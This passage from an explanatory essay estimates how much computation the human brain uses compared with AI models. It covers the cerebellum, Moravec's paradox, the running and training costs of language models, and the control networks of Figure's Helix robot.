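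That overstates the difference. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and a forward pass takes about two FLOP for each, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The backward pass, which the model needs only for learning, takes about twice as many. Counting both, GPT-3's advantage is about threefold. Compact storage still doesn't seem to have made GPT-3 need more computation than the brain, but one pass through GPT-3 may accomplish much less than a human thought.

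A commenter on the post put the requirement at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. Graphics chips reach their top speed only when they multiply full grids of numbers, but most pairs of neurons have no connection, so a chip that imitated the brain's wiring would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. This is a strong objection to copying the brain's circuits, but a weaker one to an AI whose designers choose a network that suits the chip.

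### Does a fast chip need a cerebellum?

In the fourth post of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes proposes that the cerebellum monitors signals throughout the brain, learns to predict each one, and sends it to its destination early. If a signal from the cortex normally arrives 0.3 seconds after a recognisable pattern of activity, the cerebellum can send the same signal as soon as the pattern appears. When the real signal arrives, it shows whether the prediction was right.

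Byrnes estimates that the cerebellum contains about 300,000 of these predictors, by dividing 15 million Purkinje cells into groups of 50, a group size taken from mice. Human counts are closer to 30 million Purkinje cells, which would give 600,000 predictors. He describes the theory as "just an idea" and hasn't tested it in a simulation, though he cites two earlier papers with very similar proposals.

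The theory would apply to thought as well as movement. Even the fastest axons carry signals at only about 100 metres a second, and signals in a wire travel more than a million times faster. If the whole cerebellum exists to compensate for slow axons, an AI could do without all of it, including the large part connected to association cortex. Measured by synapses, that would save little, because the whole cerebellum has only 3 to 17 percent of the synapses in the cortex and cerebellum together, compared with 0.6 to 9 percent for its movement regions.

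Faster wiring doesn't remove every delay. Byrnes notes that signals in the cortex are also delayed by passing through several processing steps, and AI systems have such steps too. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To speed this up, some developers have a small model guess the next few tokens and a large one check them. So prediction can still be useful on fast chips, though in this case it needs only a small extra network.

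The cerebellum may also do more than hide delays. Byrnes writes that an adult can live independently and hold a job without one, but the well-studied people born without one had trouble with thought as well as movement. Delays might explain some of that trouble. But early damage seems to harm thinking more than later damage does, which fits better with the cerebellum helping the cortex to learn.

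### Is reasoning cheaper than movement?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play draughts like an adult but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have been refining their senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and suggested that it seems hard only because people haven't mastered it.

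Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the research group Epoch AI, developed this argument. According to his *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), a skill is highly optimised only if it is old and being better at it helped animals to survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while mathematics meets neither. He also takes small differences between people as a sign that evolution has refined a skill for a long time. One mathematician might be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's.

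Erdil uses the argument to predict which jobs AI will automate first. The argument also suggests that reasoning needs less computing power than its share of brain tissue implies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose movement circuits do 20 percent of the brain's total computation, F, and no design could improve on them. Suppose also that everything else uses ten times as much computation as a good design would need. An AI with a body would need 0.2F + 0.08F, or 0.28F. Without a body it would need 0.08F, which is 71 percent less, whereas simple subtraction gives a saving of only 20 percent.

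Erdil acknowledges that the extra time would have added nothing if evolution found nearly the best way to control a limb early on. He takes AI's poor performance on such tasks as evidence, but not proof, that the extra time did help.

Removing the movement circuits might also impair reasoning, since Moravec thought reasoning worked only because older sensory and motor knowledge supported it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, goes further in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that no system could learn it without learning the other skills too. If so, the 0.08F in the example leaves out something that reasoning needs.

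Narayanan's main criticism is that nobody has tested whether tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for AI. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers mostly discuss the ones that fit the pattern. Nobody finds noughts and crosses interesting, because it is easy for both people and computers, and serious researchers tend to avoid predicting share prices, which is hard for both. The tasks that remain will seem to show that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI. He also points out that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until about 2012, when it improved dramatically, largely because researchers had begun to use graphics chips.

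This is a good reason to distrust the general rule. It weakens Erdil's version less, because that version depends on a skill's evolutionary history rather than on how hard the skill feels. But Erdil's version is also untested, and vision fits it poorly because vision is very old.

AI systems have become much better at mathematics and programming since Erdil put both on his list of early candidates for automation in December 2024. That fits his argument, but it also fits Narayanan's suggestion that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer immediately, as it can for many proofs and programs. Legal argument would be a better test, because it is as new in evolutionary terms as mathematics, but no program can reliably mark millions of legal arguments as good or bad. If, without such a program, AI became as good at law as it is at programming, Erdil's explanation would gain support.

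### Matching an AI model to part of the brain

A more direct way to find out whether the brain is efficient is to take a job that AI already does and compare the cost with the part of the brain that does the same job. Carlsmith tries this for vision:

1. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per photograph.
2. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the program uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
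3. People recognise more kinds of object and cope better with unusual pictures, so Carlsmith allows for a program 100 times as expensive, which brings the figure to 10¹² FLOP/s.
4. The visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith guesses that sorting images takes 1 percent of its capacity, or between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain's.
5. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

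Other reasonable guesses in steps 3 and 4 give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up". More fundamentally, he doubts whether it makes sense to ask what share of the visual cortex sorts images, and compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex also tracks where things are, predicts how they will move and keeps learning, none of which the program does.

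Language is traditionally matched to two regions of the cortex, Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which cover about three of Brodmann's 50 areas. If they take up 6 percent of the cortex, they have about a billion of its 16 billion neurons, and either 9 trillion or 24 trillion synapses, depending on which estimate of the cortex's total is right. That is at least 50 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters.

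But parameters and synapses aren't equivalent. In the visual cortex, for example, each small patch handles a different part of the view, so each patch probably has to learn separately how to detect an edge. An artificial network can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. Byrnes suspects that similar duplication explains why synapses are so numerous throughout the brain. Because a synapse performs a calculation where it stores a weight, a fact that the brain uses in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. If so, an artificial network could store the same knowledge in fewer parameters than the brain needs synapses, but it wouldn't necessarily perform fewer operations.

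Comparing a model only with the brain's language areas is also too narrow if the model does more than process language. People read computer code mainly with the multiple-demand system, not the language areas, so a language model that can program does work for which people use much more than 6 percent of the cortex.

### What a current language model uses

Mistral Large 4, an open model from October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses to produce any given token. Each takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2 × 49 billion, or 10¹¹, FLOP. The computing power it needs depends on how fast it works:

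| Activity | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Share of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing at the speed of speech (150 words a minute) | 3.3 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 0.03% |
| Writing at 50 tokens a second | 50 | 5 × 10¹² | 0.5% |
| One hundred copies writing at that speed | 5,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 50% |
| Reading 50,000 words in ten seconds | 6,700 | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 67% |

The table assumes about 1.3 tokens per word. The last row combines a reading speed that Erdil gives for many language models with Mistral Large 4's computation per token.

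At 50 tokens a second, many times faster than anyone speaks, the model uses a two-hundredth of the computing power in Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and half of that at the bottom of his range. It uses roughly as much as a brain only when it does what no person can, such as reading a novel's worth of text in seconds or working as a hundred copies at once.

Long documents make each token more expensive, because the model also compares it with the tokens that came before. In the standard design, this adds about

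4 × layers × width × number of earlier tokens

Attention to earlier tokens adds about 4 × layers × width × number of earlier tokens FLOP per token, where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. A hypothetical model with 60 layers and a width of 8,000 would need an extra 3.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token after 200,000 tokens, nearly four times the computation from the parameters alone. Many newer models use designs that reduce this extra computation.

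FLOP/s also doesn't measure how long a model takes. Models often write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and a difficult problem might take a million tokens, or 10¹⁷ FLOP. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that much computation in under two minutes, and in an hour it would do enough for 36 million tokens. So a model that writes millions of tokens to solve a problem can still use less computation than a person who works on it for an afternoon.

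For one conversation, memory speed may limit the model more than arithmetic speed does. To produce each token, the chip has to fetch all 49 billion active parameters from memory, or 49 gigabytes at one byte each. The RTX 4090 can fetch about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could produce only about 20 tokens a second even if the whole model fitted in its memory, which it doesn't. That would use less than 3 percent of its FLOP/s. Reducing the number of operations by a fifth would not speed up the model unless it also reduced the amount of data to fetch.

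How much the comparison proves depends on what the model can do. Language models now write working programs, solve hard mathematical problems and answer questions about long documents, often better than most people could. For the tasks a model does well, the computing power it uses is enough, however much the brain uses. But people can also take up unfamiliar work and figure out how to do it as they go, which Byrnes considers their strength and the important remaining difference between them and the models. Narayanan similarly argues that AI can't yet replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. The developers of the most capable models generally don't publish their sizes, so a calculation like this can't show how much computing power the best performance requires.

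### Running a model and training it

Everything so far concerns running a trained system. Training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, about a billion times as much.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses the brain to forecast how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*, she starts with how much computation the whole human brain performs, then estimates how much it would take to train an artificial network that performs the same amount. She subtracts nothing for movement. She instead raises the estimate tenfold to allow for a design less efficient than the brain's. Subtracting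 20 percent for movement would reduce that factor of ten to eight, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the forecast.

Leaving out movement can reduce the computing power needed for training by a larger percentage than that needed for running the model. A common rule of thumb for language models is that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to the model's size. Training computation is roughly proportional to size times data, so under this rule it grows with the square of the size. A model 20 percent smaller would then need 36 percent less computation to train, because 0.8² is 0.64. If movement accounted for only 6 percent of the model's size, leaving it out would reduce training computation by about 12 percent.

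Estimating training compute from a human lifetime gives a much lower figure than Cotra's method. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, estimates that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. He reasons that this should be enough to train a network for any cognitive task people can do, given the right learning method and as much data as a person takes in. He says the largest AI systems passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2023, and concludes that AI still lacked the learning method.

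The brain's 30 years of training build on millions of years of evolution, but Erdil argues that the genome is too small to pass on much of what a brain knows. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can hold two bits, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so there is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per synapse. Evolution could supply the brain's general design, its learning rules and some instincts, but each person has to learn nearly all the weights. Finding a comparably good design may still take engineers an enormous amount of computation. Erdil expects the first human-level systems to have worse learning methods than the brain and to make up for it with more computing power.

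Training a current language model can take more computation than a human brain does in 30 years, even though the finished model runs on a small fraction of a brain's computing power. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 49 billion active parameters on an assumed 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is six times Erdil's figure for 30 years of human life. The same computation could run one copy of the model at 50 tokens a second for nearly 40,000 years.

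For people, the ratio is only 20 to 1. Byrnes points out that raising a competent engineer takes 20 years of brain activity, and the engineer's next year of work takes one. He says he can't fully explain the difference. One proposal is that a brain this large would ideally learn for millions of years, but animals die too soon. Byrnes doubts that this is the main reason and thinks the brain learns in a very different way.

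### Learning from people who had bodies

The brain's training includes years of looking, reaching and walking. If reasoning develops from that experience, an AI without it might never learn to reason, or might need much more of another kind of data.

A model can learn about the physical world from text instead of by moving. People who wrote about carrying water or packing a suitcase had done those things, and their descriptions preserve much of what they learned. A model can learn from millions of such descriptions that a full cup spills when it tips. Language models can reason, which is good evidence that a system can learn to reason without moving. The children with spinal muscular atrophy scored well on reasoning tests, which suggests something similar for people, though all of them could move a little.

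Learning about the world from text takes a lot of data, however. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night for 80 years, would get through about 10.5 billion words. A training set of 20 trillion tokens has more than a thousand times as many. Part of that difference may come from learning about the world second-hand. A child who wants to know whether a block will balance can try it, while a language model depends on written descriptions that happen to cover the case. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a body, since language models also learn by a different method and absorb far more facts than any person knows.

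Narayanan's suspicion also points to a limit of the argument from text. Language models show that an AI can use the results of other people's sensory and motor experience, but not that reasoning could have arisen without anyone having that experience, or that a model contains nothing like the circuits that process it. A model that learns to predict descriptions of falling objects may develop an internal representation of how objects fall. Although its designers didn't include a motor cortex, some of its parameters may do work that in people depends partly on sensory and motor areas. The model's 49 billion parameters include these, so they are already counted in the small amount of computing power it needs to run.

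### What robots use

The best-documented robot control systems use most of their parameters for tasks other than controlling the body, which suggests that controlling a body does not take a great deal of computation. In February 2025, the American company Figure announced Helix, which controls the upper body of a humanoid robot with two networks. The larger has 7 billion parameters and interprets camera images and spoken instructions seven to nine times a second. The smaller has 80 million and turns the result into movements of the arms, hands, head and torso 200 times a second. In January 2026, Figure announced Helix 02, which added a network of about 10 million parameters to coordinate the whole body 1,000 times a second.

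With the original pair included, the two networks closest to the motors would have about 90 million of the 7.1 billion parameters, or 1.3 percent. They run more often than the large network, so their share of the computation could be higher. At one token per pass, the large network would need about 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s and the two small ones about 5 × 10¹⁰ together. But a camera image usually takes up hundreds of tokens, which greatly increases the computation the large network needs, and the small networks may handle several tokens too. Most of the computation probably goes to understanding the scene and the instruction.

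Understanding a scene well enough to act in it takes more computing power than naming what is there. Carlsmith compares EfficientNet-B2, which gives a picture one label, with EfficientDet-D7, which finds each object and marks where it is. EfficientDet-D7 uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per picture, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. An AI that never has to pick anything up could often manage without such detailed vision, so leaving out the body may save more computing power on sensing than on movement itself.

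These robots are still much clumsier than people, so the size of their networks doesn't show how much computing power human dexterity would need. Erdil expects the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be automated later than programming or mathematics, because it demands fine motor control and sharp vision. If he is right about the reason, a robot as skilled as a plumber might need far larger control networks than Helix has. But engineers might also achieve that skill with better training data and better hands, using networks about as small as today's.
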